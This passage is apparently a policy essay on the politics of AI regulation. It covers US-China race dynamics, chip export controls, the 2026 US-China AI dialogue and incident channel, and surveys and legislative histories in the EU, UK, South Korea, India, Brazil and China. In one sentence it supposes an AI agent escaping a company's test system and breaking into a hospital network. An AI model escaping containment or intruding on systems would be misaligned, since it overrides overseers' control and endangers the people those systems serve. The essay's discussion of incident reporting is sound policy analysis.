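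People who agree about China can still disagree about regulation because they disagree about the size of the risk. The numbers in the table are invented, and the assumption that the careful country always loses is strong. If a country has a long enough lead to be careful and still finish first, its average result is 95, higher than any in the table. In that case, domestic rules that cause little delay, such as audits that take a few weeks, are worth having even without an agreement, but a long pause by one country alone is harder to justify.

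Agreements also need a way to check that each side is keeping its promises. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, partly because each could detect such tests from far away. Governments can see large data centres and track some chip sales, but they would find it much harder to tell what a data centre is being used for.

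*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race and finds that teams may take more risks when they know each other's progress, since a team that is narrowly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Sharing information about accidents and safety methods would be less likely to have this effect than sharing information about capabilities.

### Controls on Chinese access to chips

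Rivalry has already produced strict AI controls, but mainly on what China can buy. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced Chinese buyers could get with a licence. In the week of the leaders' meeting in November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organizations rent. The administration could do this without a new law, while Congress was still arguing over rules for American developers.

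These controls resemble the travel ban of January 2020. They may slow a rival and give American companies more time to be careful, but they do not require anyone to use that time for safety. They also leave the risks from American models unchanged.

The controls may work less well over time. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent gave this view some support when he said that Chinese orders for the H200 were scarce because the country was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they are that far behind, the controls could still hold China back for a long time.

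### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China kept talking while they competed. They held official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesperson said Trump and Xi had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned discussions of frontier models as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

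Xi's visit to Washington in September led to commitments that both governments published. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet lists the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

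Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) also notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test system and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick warning could stop China from mistaking the accident for an attack. But nothing published in September clearly requires the United States to send one.

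The day after the next meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent made a bolder claim with less evidence to support it. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor strike would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

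China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports only Xi's position that the countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, not a joint commitment to do so. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but an unwritten promise with two possible meanings is difficult to enforce.

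Trump and Xi also differed publicly about regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's calls for safety do not prove that China would accept strict limits, because a country that is trying to catch up has an interest in slowing the leader. Trump may still accept some limits despite his resistance, since he agreed to the incident channel.

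Observers disagree about where the talks will lead. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that further talks would only manage tensions and limit risks. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful about cooperation on AI in the long term. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the September summit was useful because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even though it produced no major breakthrough.

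The talks are good evidence that rivals can agree to exchange information about AI, but they do not show that either country will give up an advantage. An agreement to test frontier models before release, with some way for each side to check the other, would be much stronger evidence of that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If Trump accepted such an agreement, he could probably persuade Republicans that cooperation is not surrender more easily than a Democratic president could, because he himself has argued for beating China.

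## Party, ethnic and religious divisions over AI in other countries

The American divide over AI regulation may not appear in other countries, because most have different parties and no lead in AI to defend. Surveys suggest that people on the left and right in other countries mostly agree that AI needs rules. They disagree more about which governments to trust to make them.

### Surveys outside the United States

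In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was above the midpoint in every country, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

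The table shows how much support differed between groups after the researchers accounted for country and the other factors.

| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| High rather than low education | +0.66 |
| Sees AI as a risk rather than an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High rather than low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18 to 34 | +0.60 |
| High rather than low trust in government | +0.12 (ns) |
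| Left rather than centre | +0.09 (ns) |
| Right rather than centre | −0.04 (ns) |

The gap between left and right was only 0.13 points, about a fifth of the gap between people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity. But party loyalty could matter by changing how risky people think AI is. If a party leader convinces a voter that AI is dangerous and the voter then wants rules, Lundgren and Tallberg's method would count that as an effect of perceived risk. They also measured ideology with three questions about economic equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, rather than asking which party people supported.

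Combining seven countries can hide a division in one of them. A left-right gap of 0.9 points in the United States and none in the other six would average about 0.13. The result is therefore good evidence that ideology does not divide people much in most of these countries, but weak evidence about any single country.

Participants also made nine choices between pairs of invented proposals. A proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Putting governments rather than technology firms in charge added 2.9 points, and so did regulating internationally rather than nationally. Ideology again made little difference. Participants in the two leading AI powers did not share the preference for international rules, as the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

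Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They built a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers help predict others, and used it to estimate that 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements for AI. That 6-point gap is a quarter of the 24-point gap between American parties in the 2026 Annenberg survey, although the questions and dates differ.

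Voting intention explained 13% of the variation in Germans' support for legal requirements for AI, while their opinion of the EU's planned AI rules explained 33%. The higher figure is not very surprising, because people who think the planned rules are too weak will usually want legal requirements. Even among those who thought the EU's plan was too strict, 73% still wanted some legal requirements.

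In most of the 25 countries surveyed for *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their government to regulate AI effectively, as Republicans were in the United States under Trump. The surveys took place in the first half of 2025 and had 28,333 participants outside the United States. In the median country, 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. The figure was lowest in Greece, at 22%, and highest in India, at 89%.

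People on the left and right also trusted different foreign regulators. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that 53% of Australians on the right and 15% on the left trusted the United States to regulate AI. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany (AfD) trusted the EU to do so, compared with 78% of non-supporters.

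Few of these people can have known much about American or European AI policy. They were probably expressing their general opinion of the United States or the EU, since people who liked either one were also more likely to trust it on AI. Neither the seven-country survey nor Pew's focuses on ethnicity or religion, so the evidence on those divisions has to come from debates over particular laws.

### The European Union

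The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. Parliament voted in June 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

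The table shows how the party groups voted. The 2024 figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and the 2026 figures from its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The percentages exclude members who did not vote.

| Group | For the AI Act, 2024 | For the postponement, 2026 | Abstained, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 97% | 99% | 1% |
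| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 99% | 88% | 9% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 90% | 84% | 16% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 91% | 76% | 20% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 64% | 17% | 83% |
| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots for Europe (2026) | 77% | 26% | 66% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (formed after the 2024 vote) | | 0% | 100% |
| The Left | 14% | 20% | 5% |
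| Whole Parliament | 85% | 65% | 27% |

The centre-right and centre-left voted together both to pass the Act and to delay part of it. Most of the opposition came from groups further to the left and right. In 2026, three right-wing groups accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, and The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against.

The right-wing groups abstained because they wanted more deregulation, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots tried to block the compromise and lost by 468 votes to 135. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act. Most Greens voted yes anyway, perhaps because the amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. Fewer members therefore wanted the delay than voted yes.

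In 2024, 71% of voting members in the two main groups to the right of the European People's Party supported the AI Act. By 2026, the European right sounded more like American opponents of regulation. Some of this reluctance was already present in 2024, when AfD members abstained. One concern in Anderson (2024), *AI*, was that governments, as well as criminals and companies, could misuse AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks later made a similar objection to Pope Leo's encyclical.

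Nationality sometimes mattered more than party. Of the French members who voted, 89% supported the Act in 2024, but 78% abstained in 2026. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that the abstainers included most French liberals and Socialists, whose groups overwhelmingly voted yes.

Parliament took 35 months to approve the AI Act after the Commission proposed it, but only seven to approve the amendment delaying the high-risk duties. An approaching deadline helped, since those duties were due to start on 2 August. National governments adopted the amendment on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026).

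EU lawmakers were willing to address racial discrimination in the AI Act, which forbids systems that use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race or religion. Migrant rights groups still objected that the Act gave migrants weaker protection from police and border agencies than other people had.

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over a scandal involving ethnic discrimination by software. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and one of its risk-scoring systems treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. By early 2023 the country had a public register of government algorithms and a new algorithm supervisor.

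The role of stigma in this case fits Lieberman's boundary theory of AIDS policy fairly well. The parents struggled to get help while officials treated them as cheats, and the country acted once it was clear they had done nothing wrong. But many native Dutch families were victims too, so the response may not have required solidarity across ethnic lines.

### The United Kingdom

Britain began studying frontier AI early but was slow to legislate. In 2023 the Conservative government hosted the Bletchley Park summit and created an institute to test advanced models, but left regulation to existing agencies. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority but had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

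Party conflict is a poor explanation for this delay. Labour did not need Conservative votes, since a British government with a large majority can usually pass its bills. The delay more plausibly happened because ministers wanted AI investment and did not want to depart too far from American policy.

Britain's fiercest parliamentary fight over AI was about copyright. In spring 2025 the House of Lords voted several times to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used, and the Labour-controlled House of Commons rejected the requirement each time. An independent peer led the rebellion with support from several parties, and the dispute divided musicians from technology companies more than left from right.

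Claims of racial bias have changed how British officials use algorithms, mainly through the courts. In August 2020 the Home Office dropped a system that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners called it racist and sued. That month, the Court of Appeal ruled that police in South Wales had not properly checked their facial recognition software for bias by race or sex. Neither case led to a general AI law.

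### South Korea

South Korea's parties passed an AI law together while they were hostile to each other. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. Yoon's party held 108 of the 300 seats, so at least 68 of the votes in favor must have come from its members.

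IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* quotes an observer who expected the law to survive the political crisis because it had so much support. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. The Assembly had amended it three weeks earlier, again by agreement between the parties, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*.

South Korea is a counterexample to the idea that affective polarization prevents AI laws. The opposition controlled the Assembly and could have passed the law alone, so Yoon's party could not have stopped it by refusing to cooperate. The party may have cooperated to get a share of the credit.

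The law was also easy to support. According to OECD (2026), it merged 19 bills, and it funds research, data infrastructure and start-ups while imposing duties on high-risk and generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Legislators who wanted safety and those who wanted growth could both vote for it, which resembles the "pseudo-consensus" behind some American state laws.

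Public concern does not explain South Korea's AI law. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in the 25 countries Pew surveyed. The share was about half in Brazil, where the main AI bill has stalled.

There is no known evidence that ethnic or religious divisions affected the Korean law. The country has small ethnic minorities, so it is a weak test of whether such divisions cause delay.

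### India

India has mostly governed AI through executive rules and guidelines, so its parties have had no major AI law to vote on. Government guidelines issued in November 2025 advised relying on existing laws for now. In February 2026 the government required online platforms to label AI-generated media, using powers it already had.

India introduced one AI measure very quickly because a chatbot had touched on national politics. In February 2024 Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and on 1 March the government told platforms to get permission before releasing untested AI models. Start-ups protested, and the government dropped the requirement two weeks later.

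Caste and religion have entered the Indian debate mainly through researchers and activists. Several studies have found that language models associate Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, with dirty or menial work. In a 2021 study, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, argued that police use of facial recognition in Delhi was likely to affect Muslims disproportionately.

There is no good evidence that these findings have divided India's parties over AI law, or sped up or slowed down legislation. Under the boundary theory, strong caste and religious divisions should make Indian legislators slow to protect the groups at risk. India's lack of a general AI law is consistent with that, but this is very weak evidence because so many countries lack one. India also has a huge software industry and a government that wants it to grow, which could also explain the lack of a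 law.

Language divisions have had a clearer influence, producing demand for more AI rather than more rules. Many Indians cannot use a chatbot that works well only in English or Hindi, and the government has funded translation tools and models for the country's other major languages.

### Brazil

Brazil shows that a unanimous vote can achieve little. In 2021 its lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed a short bill of general principles for AI by 413 votes to 15. The Senate wanted stricter rules and wrote its own bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk. A Senate committee approved that bill on 5 December 2024 (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*), and the full Senate passed it unanimously five days later.

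The bill then went back to the Chamber and stalled. Baumert wrote in *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year* (2025) that Brazil had a clear roadmap but still had no AI law. The Chamber's president agreed to hold a vote on 27 May 2026, but missed that date. In late August, more than 20 months after the Senate's vote, the Chamber had no new date for a vote, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

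Party conflict affected the content of Brazil's Senate AI bill. Right-wing senators feared that the government would use the bill to censor social media, so the drafters removed platforms' recommendation systems from the list of high-risk uses to win their votes. It is less clear that party conflict caused the bill's later delay, because Brazilian institutions were also arguing over who should supervise AI. The Brazilian Report's *Lula presents Congress with AI bill* describes a separate bill that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent to Congress to settle that dispute, while leaving the most sensitive restrictions to the Senate bill.

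Arguments about race have been prominent in Brazil's debate over police use of facial recognition. In 2019 a network of security researchers counted arrests that police had made using the technology. About 90% of the people arrested whose race was known were Black. Campaigners used such figures to demand a ban, but the Senate bill allows police to use facial recognition in some circumstances.

The vote on the Brazilian bill was unanimous despite these claims, whereas in Colorado an insurance bill in which race was central divided the parties. The comparison is rough because the Brazilian bill covered far more than discrimination. Lieberman credits Brazil's relatively weak racial boundaries for its strong AIDS policy, but they have not been enough to produce an AI law quickly.

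### AI as a foreign or colonial technology

Some critics describe AI as a new kind of colonialism, in which companies in rich countries collect data from poorer ones, hire people there cheaply to label it and sell the finished systems back. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made a similar argument about Africa in 2020. In 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and abuse.

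This frame could support strict rules for foreign companies, but governments have more often responded to dependence on foreign AI by funding their own. India approved an AI programme worth about $1.2 billion in March 2024. That July, Brazil announced a plan worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion), which included AI models trained in Portuguese. Neither country had a general AI law at the time.

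Brazil's next step shows how loosely governments can interpret technological independence. In February 2026 the Chamber approved tax breaks for data centres worth an estimated 7 billion reais over three years, according to Lokmat Times' *Brazilian Chamber approves special tax regime for Data Centres* (2026). Foreign companies could benefit too. The bill on AI rules was still pending when the Chamber approved the tax breaks.

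Countries with no recent colonial grievance against the United States also want their own AI. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build Korean models. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites research on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which all presented AI as inevitable and used that claim to argue for national leadership. Economic competition may therefore explain the demand for domestic AI at least as well as colonial history does.

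Governments have acted quickly against particular foreign products. Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's eyes to prove they are human, nine days after its launch in July 2023. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, within two weeks of the release that made it famous. Officials in both countries relied mainly on data protection concerns. They could act because a law and a regulator were already in place, though foreign ownership may have made the decisions more popular.

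The seven-country survey gives little sign that ordinary people see AI as colonial. We would expect people who did to want national control and distrust technology firms. But participants in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules to national ones. Brazilians slightly favored technology firms over governments as rule-makers, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between the two. Some participants may have been thinking of domestic firms, so this is only indirect evidence.

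Similarly, Pew found that at least 60% of people in India, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans.

### China

In China, no opposition party can delay a law. The government published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final version took effect that August. The rules require companies to keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination by ethnicity or belief.

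The government moved quickly partly because censorship was already a priority, with agencies and laws to enforce it, so regulators could extend familiar controls to a new technology. The rules are therefore much weaker evidence that a one-party state acts quickly on catastrophic risk than that it acts quickly on censorship.

Ethnic boundaries in China have shaped how AI is used more visibly than how it is regulated. In 2020 the research group IPVM found a report describing Huawei's test of face recognition software that could alert police to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

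### Why some governments legislated sooner

A government with a domestic AI industry has something to lose from regulation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, when France and Germany both had promising developers. Britain's reluctance to regulate also fits this explanation. But South Korea and China have large AI industries and regulated early, while Brazil has no frontier developer and is still waiting for a law. Industry seems to explain the content of laws better than their timing. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* notes that South Korea was trying to regulate AI while keeping its technology companies competitive, and the country's mild penalties are consistent with that.

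Administrative capacity matters more after a law passes. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. A capable government may also see less need for a law. Britain could test advanced models through its institute without one. Similarly, more effective European governments waited longer to impose COVID-19 restrictions. In Brazil, the data protection agency and other regulators have begun to make their own AI rules while Congress delays, which could reduce the pressure for a general law.

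Governments also copy each other. Brazil's Senate bill, like the EU's AI Act, regulates AI systems according to their risk. A member of South Korea's National Assembly first introduced an AI bill in July 2020, nine months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so copying the EU cannot explain why South Korea started legislating. It might help explain the timing of the final vote, because the Assembly passed its law nine months after the European Parliament approved the Act.

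Governments can copy each other's delays as well as their laws. EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties on 7 May 2026, and Brazil's Chamber missed its planned vote on 27 May. The Chamber was already slow, so the timing is weak evidence that the EU's decision influenced it, but Brazilian opponents of strict rules can now point out that even the EU needed more time.
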